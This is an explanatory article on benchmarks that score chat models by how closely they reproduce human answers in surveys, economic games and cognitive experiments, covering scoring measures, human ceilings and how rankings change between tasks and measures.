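# Comparing chat models by how closely they match human responses: why rankings change between experiments and what a single score hides

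## What does it mean for a chat model to respond like people?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Since about 2023, researchers in psychology, economics and political science have given language models questionnaires, laboratory tasks and economic games that people had already completed, and measured how closely the models' answers match people's. This agreement is the model's behavioural alignment. Many studies now test dozens of models and rank them by it.

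In AI safety, "alignment" has another, better-known meaning: whether a system complies with human preferences and values. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two senses in a footnote to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. The two can conflict. People misjudge odds, and some believe in conspiracies. A model that gives such answers as often as people do is behaviourally well aligned, but few would want it as an assistant.

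### Models, benchmarks and leaderboards

Every chat model starts as a base model, which its makers train only to predict text in a large body of writing. Given a question, a base model continues the text in some plausible way, possibly with another question. The makers then train it further to follow requests, to give answers that people rate highly, or to reason step by step towards correct solutions. This post-training turns the base model into a chat model, the kind of assistant that most users know.

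Claude (from Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI) and Gemini (Google) are proprietary models. Users send text to the company's service and get text back, but the company keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the model, private. Anyone can download and run the weights of open models, such as those in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. These families often include both a base model and its chat version. Makers of the strongest proprietary models do not release the base versions, as Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emulate or Estimate?*, so comparisons of base and chat models rely on open ones.

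A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a list of models sorted by score. Most AI benchmarks have an answer key, as a mathematics exam does. Here, a record of what people did replaces the answer key. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark CogGym by converting 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, so a model that answers them differently from people is not wrong.

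### One survey item, from the people to the score

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which combines data from 20 sources, includes the survey question "How would you describe your household's financial situation?" Four of the options range from living comfortably to not having enough for basic expenses, and the fifth is "refused."

The human answers come from the American Trends Panel, a representative panel of US residents that the Pew Research Center pays to take surveys. Each question in this dataset has 5,339 answers on average. Hu and colleagues count how many people chose each option and convert the counts into shares that sum to one. This step removes the individual respondents and leaves a distribution for the model to reproduce.

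The model then receives a line describing the group ("You are from the United States"), the question and the options. A base model gets a prompt that breaks off just after an opening bracket, so that the next thing to predict is an option's letter, and the researchers read off the probability of each letter. A chat model gets an instruction to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option, in whole numbers that add up to 100. (Other studies have the model answer many times as a single respondent and count the results.)

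Now the two distributions can be set side by side. The figures below are illustrative.

| Answer | People | Model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live comfortably | 34% | 25% | 9 |
| Meet basic expenses, a little left over | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| Just meet basic expenses | 23% | 28% | 5 |
| Not enough for basic expenses | 12% | 10% | 2 |
| Refused | 1% | 2% | 1 |

The gaps add up to 22 points. Half of that, 11 points (0.11), is the share of the model's answers that would have to move to another option for the columns to match. Hu and colleagues rescale this distance relative to that of a uniform guess, then average over thousands of items to give each model a single leaderboard score.

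*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a model one respondent's demographic details and one item from a personality questionnaire, and asks for that respondent's answer. Its individual-level score compares each prediction with that person's answer, and its distribution-level score compares the pooled predictions with the distribution of human answers.

### The measures

Accuracy is the simplest individual-level score. With N people, where yᵢ is the answer of person i and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for that person:

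Accuracy = (number of people for whom ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / N

Near misses are penalized as much as large errors. For example, predicting "live comfortably" for someone with a little money left over counts the same as predicting it for someone who cannot cover the basics.

Mean absolute error takes the size of the miss into account:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Huang and colleagues use absolute error for quantities such as moves in a game, personality scores and age. This measure does not show whether predictions are too high or too low. It also does not penalize a lack of variety, since a model that knows nothing about the individuals scores best by predicting the median for everyone.

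Wu and colleagues use a squared correlation for the many psychology experiments that are about averages. They run each model ten times on every trial and pair its mean response with the human mean. The score is R² = r², where r is the Pearson correlation across those pairs, and a score of 1 means the pairs fall exactly on a straight line. The score doesn't depend on the spread of answers around each mean or on the overall level, so a model that rates every culprit 20 points more blameworthy than people do can still score 1. Squaring also removes the sign, so in principle a model whose mean ratings fell in a straight line as the human means rose would score 1 too.

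The distance in the household example is the total variation distance. With pₖ for the share of people who choose option k and qₖ for the model's share:

TVD = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Hu and colleagues preferred it to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, because that divergence becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. Total variation distance doesn't account for the order of the options.

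Wasserstein distance does. Its other name, earth mover's distance, describes the idea: picture each distribution as a heap of earth, and multiply the amount that has to move by how far it has to go. For K evenly spaced options, with F(k) and G(k) for the shares of people and of model answers at option k or below:

W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(K−1) − G(K−1)|

Suppose everyone in a group says they live comfortably, the top option on a four-step scale. Two models give that answer 90% of the time. For the other 10%, one model picks the next option down and the other picks the bottom option. Both have a total variation distance of 0.10, but their Wasserstein distances are 0.10 and 0.30. Because scales differ in length, *ChronoCulture* (2026), a benchmark of cultural attitudes over time, divides the Wasserstein distance by the largest distance possible on the scale. Other studies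 leave it in raw steps, so figures from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

The weakness of Wasserstein distance is that researchers must decide how far apart the options are, and "refused" has no place on that scale. Grief-Albert and colleagues drop the refusals and recompute the shares. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Wasserstein distance next to the Jensen–Shannon distance, which treats the options as unordered categories and so can include refusals. The two choices can give the same model different scores, though neither is wrong. All these distribution-level distances ignore who gave which answer. If a model swapped the answers of rich and poor respondents, the distance for the whole population would not change.

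Negative log-likelihood works with the probability pᵢ that the model assigned to the answer that person i really gave:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

Binz and colleagues calculate negative log-likelihood on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. As the model reads the transcript of one person's session, the researchers record the probability it assigns to each of the person's responses. If a response spans several tokens (the words or word fragments that a model handles), they add up the tokens' negative log probabilities. They then average over responses, and a lower score is better. The measure ignores the order of the options, so a model gets no credit for assigning probability to an option next to the one the person chose. It also has no fixed scale, because noisy human behaviour raises the lowest score that any model could reach. Calculating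 it requires access to a model's probabilities, and the three model families that Binz and colleagues tested are all open.

### A 60/40 split with two winners

Suppose that 60% of people choose answer A and 40% choose B, and that we know nothing about the individuals. Model X always answers A. Model Y answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

Suppose 60% of people answer A and 40% answer B. Model X always answers A, so it predicts the right answer for 60% of people. Model Y answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so it matches a randomly chosen person's answer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). But Y's distribution of answers matches the population's exactly, while X's differs from it by a total variation distance of ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.40.

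| Measure | Model X (always A) | Model Y (60/40 at random) | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 52% | X |
| Mean absolute error (A = 0, B = 1) | 0.40 | 0.48 | X |
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0 | Y |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | 0 | Y |
| Negative log-likelihood | infinite | 0.67 | Y |

So each model is "more human" by some measure, and more data would not settle the matter. Negative log-likelihood, in the last row, favours Y even though it scores individual answers, because X gave no probability to answer B, which 40% of people chose. Even if X were adjusted to put 99% on A, it would score 1.85.

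The same thing happens with real models. Huang and colleagues ranked 20 of them at both levels. Centaur-70B, an open model further trained on psychology experiments, came 2nd for distributions and 18th for individuals.

### The human ceiling

In this example, a person drawn at random from the same population would agree with another random person 52% of the time, the same as Y. X therefore has a higher accuracy than a real person would. High accuracy can be useful, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of how human-like a model is.

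A score therefore needs a reference point taken from people. The human ceiling is the score one sample of people gets when used to predict another. Wu and colleagues split the participants of an experiment into random halves, score one half against the other, and repeat this 100 times. Half a sample is noisier than a whole one, so they use the standard Spearman–Brown correction to estimate the score for the full sample. For text experiments, the ceiling is an R² of 0.93, and the best model scores 0.59. When the score is a distance, lower is better, so the human reference point is a floor instead of a ceiling. Huang and colleagues estimate this floor by resampling the human answers, and *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) likewise reports the disagreement between human samples, with a 95% interval.

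Measurements of how closely a model matches human responses are less certain when the human sample is small. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with narrow demographic groups from the World Values Survey, and resamples the human answers to give an interval for each distance. The interval is about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people and less than 0.05 for groups of more than 300. With ten respondents, a small difference between two models may reflect only which people took part.

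### What people want the rankings for

One use for a model that responds like people is to pilot experiments. Experiments with people take time and money, and a model that predicts the results well could help researchers decide which ones to run. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) have this kind of screening in mind in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) offers some support, citing work in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of experimental effects, in many cases more reliably than human experts. A constant offset does little harm for this purpose, and the correlation between model and human means is a reasonable guide.

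Simulating respondents is a more demanding use, in which the model stands in for the people themselves, as a cheap survey sample or, in an example from Binz and colleagues, as a patient on whom psychiatrists can practise. A simulated population in which everyone gives the majority answer is useless for this, even if it predicts individual people's answers accurately, so the distribution-level scores matter most. Grief-Albert and colleagues add that the choice of model should depend on whether the user needs text from individual "respondents" or only the percentages.

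Some cognitive scientists want to use a model as a working hypothesis about how the mind produces its answers. The model must then closely fit individual responses on each trial, and negative log-likelihood is the natural measure of that fit. This use of models is the most disputed. Wu and colleagues cite theorists who argue that fully replicating human behaviour with an AI model is an intractable problem. Even a good fit would not show that the model works the way the mind does, since two systems can give the same answers for different reasons.

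## Do the same models come out ahead in every experiment?

No model leads in every experiment, though two come close. BehaviorBench is a good test of this because Huang and colleagues ran the same 20 models on 12 quite different tasks. They published the benchmark in June 2026 and later revised it, replacing six of the models. The figures below come from the revision unless stated otherwise, and its newest models date from July 2026.

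Fourteen of the models are general-purpose, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. The other six are behavioural models, which researchers trained further on records of what people said or did. These are Centaur-70B, four versions of Socrates (trained on social-science data) and OSim-8B (trained on conversations and role-play).

### Twelve tasks and their leaders

Much of the human data comes from MobLab, a platform for economic games, where 76,035 people left usable records between 2015 and 2023. In its Dictator game, one player divides $100 and the other receives a share. In the Ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the Trust game, an investor sends money to a banker, who decides how much to return. In the Public Goods game, players choose how much to put into a common pot. In the Bomb Risk game, they choose how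 many boxes to open, knowing that one hides a bomb. Push/Pull is a prisoner's dilemma, in which players choose between cooperating and acting in their own interest. In the Beauty Contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

The questionnaire data are 19,630 people's answers to a 50-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Half of them were 22 or younger. The benchmark therefore compares models with MobLab players and a rather young set of test-takers, and a model could do better or worse against other people. Another task comes from economics and behavioural-science papers published in 2025, and the last comes from an economics olympiad for school students.

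The table gives the best of all 20 models on each task. Lower is better for errors and Wasserstein distances, and higher is better for percentages. Huang and colleagues rescale every choice in the games to a range of 0 to 100.

| What the model has to produce | Best individual-level score | Best distribution-level score (Wasserstein) |
|---|---|---|
| A first move in a game, from the rules alone | – | Socrates-Llama3-8B-SFT, 16.3 |
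| A person's next move, from earlier rounds | Claude Opus 5, error 17.7 | GPT-4.1, 6.9 |
| A person's first move, from their play in other games | Socrates-Qwen-14B-DPO, error 24.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.3 |
| A questionnaire answer, from demographics | GPT-5.6 Sol, 32.4% | Centaur-70B, 0.43 |
| The next questionnaire answer, from earlier ones | GPT-5.6 Sol, 43.1% | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.43 |
| A masked questionnaire answer, from the person's other answers | Claude Opus 5, 49.0% | Claude Opus 5, 0.34 |
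| A personality score, from demographics | Claude Opus 5, error 6.3 | Centaur-70B, 3.23 |
| A personality score, from the other four scores | Claude Opus 5, error 6.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.60 |
| A person's age, from personality scores | Claude Opus 5, error 9.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.67 |
| A winning number in the Beauty Contest | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, 17% of sessions | – |
| A missing part of a research paper's summary | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.477 | – |
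| Answers to economics olympiad questions | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.6% | – |

Six different models lead the nine distribution-level columns. DeepSeek V3.2 is the best general-purpose model at first moves. Its distance of 16.9 is level with Centaur's and slightly worse than the small Socrates model's. But on the masked answers, it ties for 12th among the 14 general-purpose models.

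Some leads are tiny. Claude Opus 5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on masked answers by half a percentage point. The last three tasks in the table don't measure resemblance to people, though they count towards the individual-level leaderboard. The olympiad has an answer key, the Beauty Contest task rewards beating the human players, and the research-paper task compares the model's text with a summary of the real paper.

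### A rank correlation, step by step

A list of winners shows only which model came first, while a rank correlation compares the whole order. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when one doesn't help predict the other. The two rankings compared here cover the 14 general-purpose models, one on first moves in games and the other on masked questionnaire answers. Both use the Wasserstein distance, to isolate the effect of the task.

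We rank the models on each task from the smallest distance to the largest. Tied models each get the average of the places they share, so two models tied for 2nd and 3rd both get 2.5. We then subtract each model's rank on one task from its rank on the other, square the differences, and add up the squares.

| Model | Games: distance | Rank | Masked answers: distance | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
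| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 12.5 | 132.25 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.4 | 2 | 0.38 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 3 | 0.36 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.2 | 4 | 0.47 | 12.5 | 72.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.6 | 5 | 0.36 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6 | 0.40 | 8.5 | 6.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 7 | 0.40 | 8.5 | 2.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0 | 8 | 0.37 | 4 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 9 | 0.34 | 1 | 64 |
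| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 10 | 0.66 | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 11 | 0.38 | 6 | 25 |
| HY3 | 30.0 | 12 | 0.41 | 10.5 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 31.3 | 13 | 0.41 | 10.5 | 6.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 14 | 0.38 | 6 | 64 |

The squares add up to 429. With n models and Σd² for that sum, Spearman's formula gives

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 429) / (14 × 195) = 0.057

The formula is exact only when there are no ties. A Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks accounts for ties and gives 0.049, so a model's rank on one task is almost useless for predicting its rank on the other.

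That correlation describes these 14 models and is only weak evidence about models in general. With so few models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.5 to nearly 0.6, so the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction. Even this interval is probably too narrow, since it treats the models as independent and several of them come from the same makers. The result also depends heavily on DeepSeek V3.2, which is first on one task and near the bottom on the other. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.26.

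Model rankings also depend on the task. Across the 36 pairs formed by the nine tasks with a distribution-level score, rankings correlate at about 0.24 on average. Rankings on the two questionnaire tasks that show a person's other answers agree quite well, at 0.69, but rankings on two game tasks, predicting a person's next move and predicting their first move from other games, correlate at −0.24. Models that do well on one task have some tendency to do well on others, but it is too weak to choose a model for a new experiment by.

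The difference between the two tasks' prompts may explain the near-zero result, though nobody has tested this here. In the first-move task, the model reads that it is a player in an economics game and has to name one choice. It gets the same prompt 200 times per game, with no information about any person, so its answers vary only through the model's own randomness. In the masked task, every prompt contains a different person's answers, so even a model that always gives its most likely answer produces varied answers across people.

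### One game at a time

The games score in the table is an average over nine roles, which Huang and colleagues report separately in an appendix. Eight different general-purpose models lead on at least one role. DeepSeek V3.2 is closest to people as the dictator and as the responder in the Ultimatum game, GLM-5.2 as the proposer, GPT-5.6 Terra as the investor and Claude Opus 5, by a very small margin, as the banker. GPT-5.6 Sol is closest in the Public Goods game, GPT-4.1 in Bomb Risk, Llama 3.3 in the Beauty Contest and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Push/Pull.

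Some games can hardly rank the models because most of them tie. Nine of the 14 models have a distance of exactly 25.8 in the Dictator game, and 11 have 17.7 in Bomb Risk. Most likely, the tied models in each game all gave the same answer nearly every time. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (2024), an earlier comparison of five chatbot families in similar games, also found that the chatbots' choices were highly concentrated.

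Push/Pull shows how far apart two models can score when each always gives one answer. With only two options on a scale from 0 to 100, the Wasserstein distance is the gap in percentage points between the human and model shares for either option. The three Claude models all score 57.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 43.0. These scores fit a human split of 57 to 43, with the Claude models always making the less popular choice and Sol always making the more popular one. Sol's lower score is better, but none of the four models resembles a population in which both choices are common.

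The Push/Pull game also shifts the averages. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from 3rd to 5th among the general-purpose models, and DeepSeek's lead over GLM-5.2 shrinks from 3.5 points to about 0.3.

Rankings can also change when the prompt includes information about the players. When models see a person's earlier rounds of Push/Pull and predict the next move, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the smallest distance of the 20 models, 0.8, but it is tied for worst at simulating first moves. Two tables in the same appendix therefore support opposite conclusions about whether Sonnet 4.6 plays the prisoner's dilemma the way people do.

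### The same models under another measure

Huang and colleagues rank models by mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over tasks. Centaur-70B rises from 18th on the individual-level list to 2nd on the distribution-level list, while Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 3rd to 9th and GPT-5.6 Sol from 4th to 11th.

Most of the movement between the two rankings comes from the measure. Part of it could come from the tasks, because the individual-level ranking averages 11 tasks and the distribution-level ranking averages nine. But when both rankings use only the eight tasks that have both kinds of score, Opus 4.6 still goes from 5th to 9th, Sol from 3rd to 12th and Centaur from 18th to 3rd.

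The questionnaire task with demographics is the clearest case. Sol picks the person's actual answer 32.4% of the time, more often than any other model, while Centaur does so 24.7% of the time. But Centaur's answers as a whole have a Wasserstein distance of 0.43 from people's, the smallest of the 20 models, while Sol's distance is 0.88, ranking 13th.

Good individual predictions tend to bunch together, as Model X's did in the 60/40 example. A forecaster who knows only a few details about each person can minimize squared error by predicting the average answer among people who share those details. If the details account for a quarter of the variance in people's answers, the predictions will have half the standard deviation of the answers.

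This also suggests that the two measures should agree more when the prompt reveals more about a person, because a good forecaster then relies less on the average. Among the 14 general-purpose models, the rankings by accuracy and by Wasserstein distance correlate at 0.72 when the prompt includes the person's other answers, but at only 0.12 when it includes demographics. These are two of the eight tasks, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

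Huang and colleagues directly measured how tightly the models' answers bunch together. For each of seven models that reached the top five on either list, they divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by the standard deviation of people's answers, then averaged this ratio over the nine tasks. The average was between 0.53 and 0.70 for the six general-purpose models and 0.93 for Centaur. Huang and colleagues also measured bias, the gap between the model's mean and the human mean, in human standard deviations.

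The Wasserstein distance depends on both the bias, b, and the ratio of the spreads, s. If the human and model answers each followed a bell curve, the distance in human standard deviations would be the average absolute value of b + (1 − s)Z, where Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The fourth column below gives this value for five of the seven models.

| Model | Spread (people = 1) | Bias | Approximate distance | Individual-level place | Distribution-level place |
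|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 2nd | 1st |
| Centaur-70B | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 18th | 2nd |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 1st | 3rd |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 4th | 11th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 3rd | 9th |

The approximation is crude because the real answers are not bell-shaped and the inputs are averages over nine tasks. Still, it puts the top three in the right order and separates them from the two models that fell. It also shows that the rankings depend on bias as well as spread. Centaur ranks high because of its spread, as its bias is unremarkable. Claude Opus 5 has the narrowest spread of all but still comes 3rd because its averages are the closest to people's. Sol's answers are more varied than Opus 5's, but it ranks eight places lower because its answers centre on the wrong values.

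### Two models near the top of both lists

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 are the only models in the top three on both leaderboards, which is evidence that the rankings aren't arbitrary. Among the 14 general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first on four of the nine distribution-level tasks and never lower than 7th on the others. Qwen3-4B, by far the smallest of the 14, never ranks higher than 7th on these tasks. The two leaderboards correlate at about 0.7 among these 14 models. The largest reversal involves Centaur, which is a different kind of model.

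The two leaders also do fairly well when the models are asked in a different way. Every distribution-level score so far comes from collecting many separate answers. Huang and colleagues also asked 17 of the models to state the whole distribution as text, using a single question per population. Averaging each model's rank over the nine tasks puts Opus 5 first and Gemini 3.1 Pro fourth. The two methods' rankings correlate at 0.51 across the 17 models, so they partly agree, but some models rank very differently. Sol, 11th on the main distribution-level list, is second here. Its distance in the first-move task falls from 24.9 to 6.5, so it can describe how a population plays far better than it can imitate one. Centaur comes last, and its distance on that task nearly doubles, from 16.9 to 32.3.

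Model rankings also differ between tasks when stated percentages are used. For the 13 general-purpose models with stated distributions, the rank correlation between first moves and masked answers is 0.32, higher than before but still low.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 are reasonable first choices for an experiment like these on average, but they can be poor choices for particular tasks. Opus 5 ranks 9th of the 14 general-purpose models at simulating first moves in games, and in the Public Goods experiment, 10 of the other 13 models were closer to people than Opus 5 was.

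### What training on human behaviour changes

Good individual predictions tend to bunch together, which may make it hard for one model to do well on both measures. Huang and colleagues tried to build a model that does. They further trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B, on 649,394 examples covering 11 of the 12 tasks. No person in the training examples appears in the test data, though the games and questionnaire items are mostly the same.

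Both models improved much more on distribution-level scores (46% to 63%) than on individual-level scores (4.0% to 12.3%). A model needs only the overall pattern to learn how a population answers a question, but to predict how one particular person will answer, it needs information about that person, which more training cannot supply if the prompt lacks it.

The June version of the paper gives task-by-task results for the two trained models, under the name Be.FM-1.5. Training reduced Qwen3-4B's distance on first moves in games from 26.9 to 7.0 and Llama's from 24.2 to 8.9. Both then beat every general-purpose model in the revised table, including ones that are probably far larger. When the task was to predict first moves from a person's play in other games, training brought Llama's responses as a group closer to the human ones, cutting its distance from 14.9 to 6.5, but slightly raised its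 average error for individuals, from 26.4 to 27.8.

Familiarity with the games explains some of the gain, so Huang and colleagues kept Push/Pull out of the training. The distance on first moves in that game still fell, from 18.2 to 8.6 for Qwen3-4B and from 45.3 to 23.1 for Llama. When predicting the next move from earlier rounds, Llama improved from 12.8 to 3.1, but Qwen3-4B got worse, from 4.0 to 15.5. One held-out game is weak evidence that the training carries over to new experiments.

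Training also lowered the smaller model's accuracy on the economics olympiad, from 73.9% to 53.3%. Most of the loss was on the 41 questions for which the original model had written out some working, where accuracy fell from 81.0% to 27.8%. In one question about wages and working hours, the original model calculated the correct answer, while the trained version gave a wrong letter straight away.

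## Where do proprietary models lead, and where do open models match them?

Proprietary models clearly lead in experiments that use images or video. Their lead on text is small, and an open model comes first on some tasks. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 came first among general-purpose models at matching people's first moves in games. The broadest comparison of the two groups is CogGym, which Wu and colleagues released in September 2026. Its experiments (91 text, 82 image and 85 video) mostly test everyday reasoning, such as judging what caused an event, what another person knows, whether an action is wrong or how objects will move.

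### One file for people and models

Psychologists build their experiments in many different programs. CogGym stores each experiment as a single file in a common format, the Experiment Markup Language. The file contains the instructions, trials, possible responses and human data. An AI agent drafts the file from the original materials, and CogGym displays the draft as a web page. A researcher compares that page with the original experiment and sends corrections to the agent until the two match. This takes about an hour per experiment.

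The same file generates the web page for people and the prompt for a model. In one sample trial, a ball hits a switch and a machine turns on. A person rates how much the ball caused this by moving a slider between 0 ("not at all") and 100 ("completely"). A model gets the same story, question and scale as text, is told to act as a participant in a cognitive science experiment, and replies with a number.

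Most of the human data come from the original studies, whose participants never saw the converted version. To check the conversion, Wu and colleagues reran 15 randomly chosen experiments on CogGym with 521 new participants. The new average responses matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, so the conversion seems to preserve most of what the experiments measured.

Wu and colleagues calculate R² from pairs of values, one from the model and one from people. Each slider supplies the model's mean over ten runs and people's mean. Each multiple-choice option supplies the share of the model's runs that chose it and the share of people who did. R² is calculated separately for each type of answer and then averaged within the experiment. If a model scored 0.70 on an experiment's sliders and 0.40 on its multiple-choice questions, its score for that experiment would be 0.55. All experiments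 get equal weight, however many trials they have. Ten runs seem to be enough, since the text score of one open model, Gemma 4 26B, stayed at 0.48 or 0.49 with anything from five to 50 runs.

CogGym also has a distribution-level score, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. It uses stated percentages because a model's ten runs vary much less than ten people's answers.

### Close on text, far apart on images and video

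The table gives the R² of the best models in each group, with standard errors. A standard error is roughly how much an average would typically change if the researchers had used a different set of similar experiments.

| | Text | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best proprietary model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.59 ± 0.03 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.58 ± 0.03 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.43 ± 0.03 |
| Best from another proprietary maker | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.55 ± 0.03 | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, 0.47 ± 0.03 | – |
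| Best open model | GLM 5.2, 0.53 ± 0.03 | Qwen3.5 Flash 35B, 0.39 ± 0.03 | Qwen3.5 Flash 35B, 0.13 ± 0.03 |
| Random answers | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |

Wu and colleagues don't mark which models are open. The table lists GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.5 Flash as open because their makers have released the weights of many models in both families. Without these two, the best open scores would be 0.50 on text (DeepSeek V4 Pro), 0.34 on images (Kimi K2.5) and 0.12 on video (Qwen3-VL 32B).

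If two averages each have an independent error of 0.03, the gap between them has an error of √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.04. Gemini's lead over GLM on text is 0.06, about one and a half times that error. Claude Opus 4.7's lead over GLM is only 0.02, well within the error. The gaps between GPT-5.2 (0.51) or Grok 4.3 (0.52) and a group of open models at 0.49 or 0.50 are also within it. The actual errors are probably somewhat smaller, because the models were tested on the same experiments and tend to do well on the same ones. Even so, the evidence for a proprietary lead on text comes mainly from Gemini.

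Gemini's lead over the best open model is much larger on images (0.19) and larger still on video (0.30). But only Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen models have video scores, so the video result is more a comparison of those two companies than of proprietary and open models in general.

The video gap may also be overstated. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 179 experiments with enough individual human data to check the reliability of people's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average R² is only 0.23 on the 62 video experiments in this subset, but 0.43 on all 85 video experiments. These figures imply an average of about 0.97 on the other 23, which is higher than the human ceiling for video of 0.92. The data behind the two averages therefore probably differ in some way beyond which experiments are included.

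The subset changes the order on text too. Grok 4.3 comes first with 0.60, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.59 and two Claude models with 0.58. Qwen3.5 Flash follows with 0.57, ahead of GPT-5.2, while GLM 5.2 isn't in the top ten. Qwen rose from 0.49, which is slightly more than it could have gained from dropping 11 of the 91 text experiments, even if it had scored zero on all 11. The discrepancy may arise because some models lack scores for some experiments, and it is a reason not to read much into differences of a few hundredths.

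On the distribution-level score, where lower is better, the proprietary lead mostly disappears:

- On text, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM 5.2 tie at 0.10.
- On images, the open Kimi K2.5 is closest to people at 0.15, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 score 0.17.
- On video, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.25 and Qwen3.5 Flash 0.27, a gap smaller than its error.

The two nearly tied results on video are both poor, since spreading the answers evenly over the scale or options would score 0.29. The same method would score 0.28 on text and 0.26 on images, so the leading open models have learned a good deal about how people's answers vary on those two.

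Wu and colleagues break the results down by topic only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so we can't tell from their results whether open models catch up on particular topics. Gemini's fit is lowest for physical reasoning, with a mean R² of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. No topic seems reliably easy, because the same model can fit one experiment almost perfectly and another hardly at all, even when both come from one paper. In the 15 repeated experiments, Gemini's R² ranged from 0.15 on a video experiment to 0.95 on a text one.

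### Word ratings

Psychologists who study language need ratings of thousands of words, such as how familiar a word is, how concrete its meaning is or at what age people learn it. A model can supply these cheaply. The researcher describes the two ends of the scale, gives a few example words for each and asks the model to rate each word with a number. The researcher then checks the results against ratings from people.

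Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) report in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* that proprietary models are significantly better than open ones at estimating psycholinguistic norms. Their evidence is their own experience with such tasks in several languages, which is useful but weaker than a benchmark that gives every model the same words. They got their best results from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4.5, a later and more expensive model, did worse, so a company's newest model isn't necessarily its best for this task.

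Further training can matter as much as the choice of model. Conde and colleagues report that model ratings of how familiar English words are had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.8 without further training and 0.9 after training on some of the human ratings. They recommend an open model whenever its correlation is good enough, because other researchers can then reproduce the work exactly.

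Published word ratings are available online, so a model may have seen them in training. It would then do well on those words without being equally good at rating new ones. Outsiders can't rule this out for proprietary models, because their makers don't disclose the training data. Conde and colleagues therefore advise testing on newly collected ratings.

### Invented Italian words

In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) tested five models on invented words. People have intuitions about what these words might mean, partly because their sounds and spellings resemble those of real words. In the first experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. In the second, 60 other speakers saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment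 had 50 items.

The score is the percentage of choices on which a model agrees with an individual participant, so guessing gives 50%. People typically split about 70 to 30 on these items, so the best possible score is around 70%. The results below are for the plain prompt. fastText is an older, much simpler program that represents a word by the overlapping strings of letters in it.

| Model | Access | Choosing between invented words | Choosing between real words |
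|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 50.2% | 56.4% |
| o4-mini | Proprietary | 56.1% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 54.3% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| Minerva-7B | Open | 58.8% | 50.7% |
| fastText | Open | 66.3% | 58.1% |

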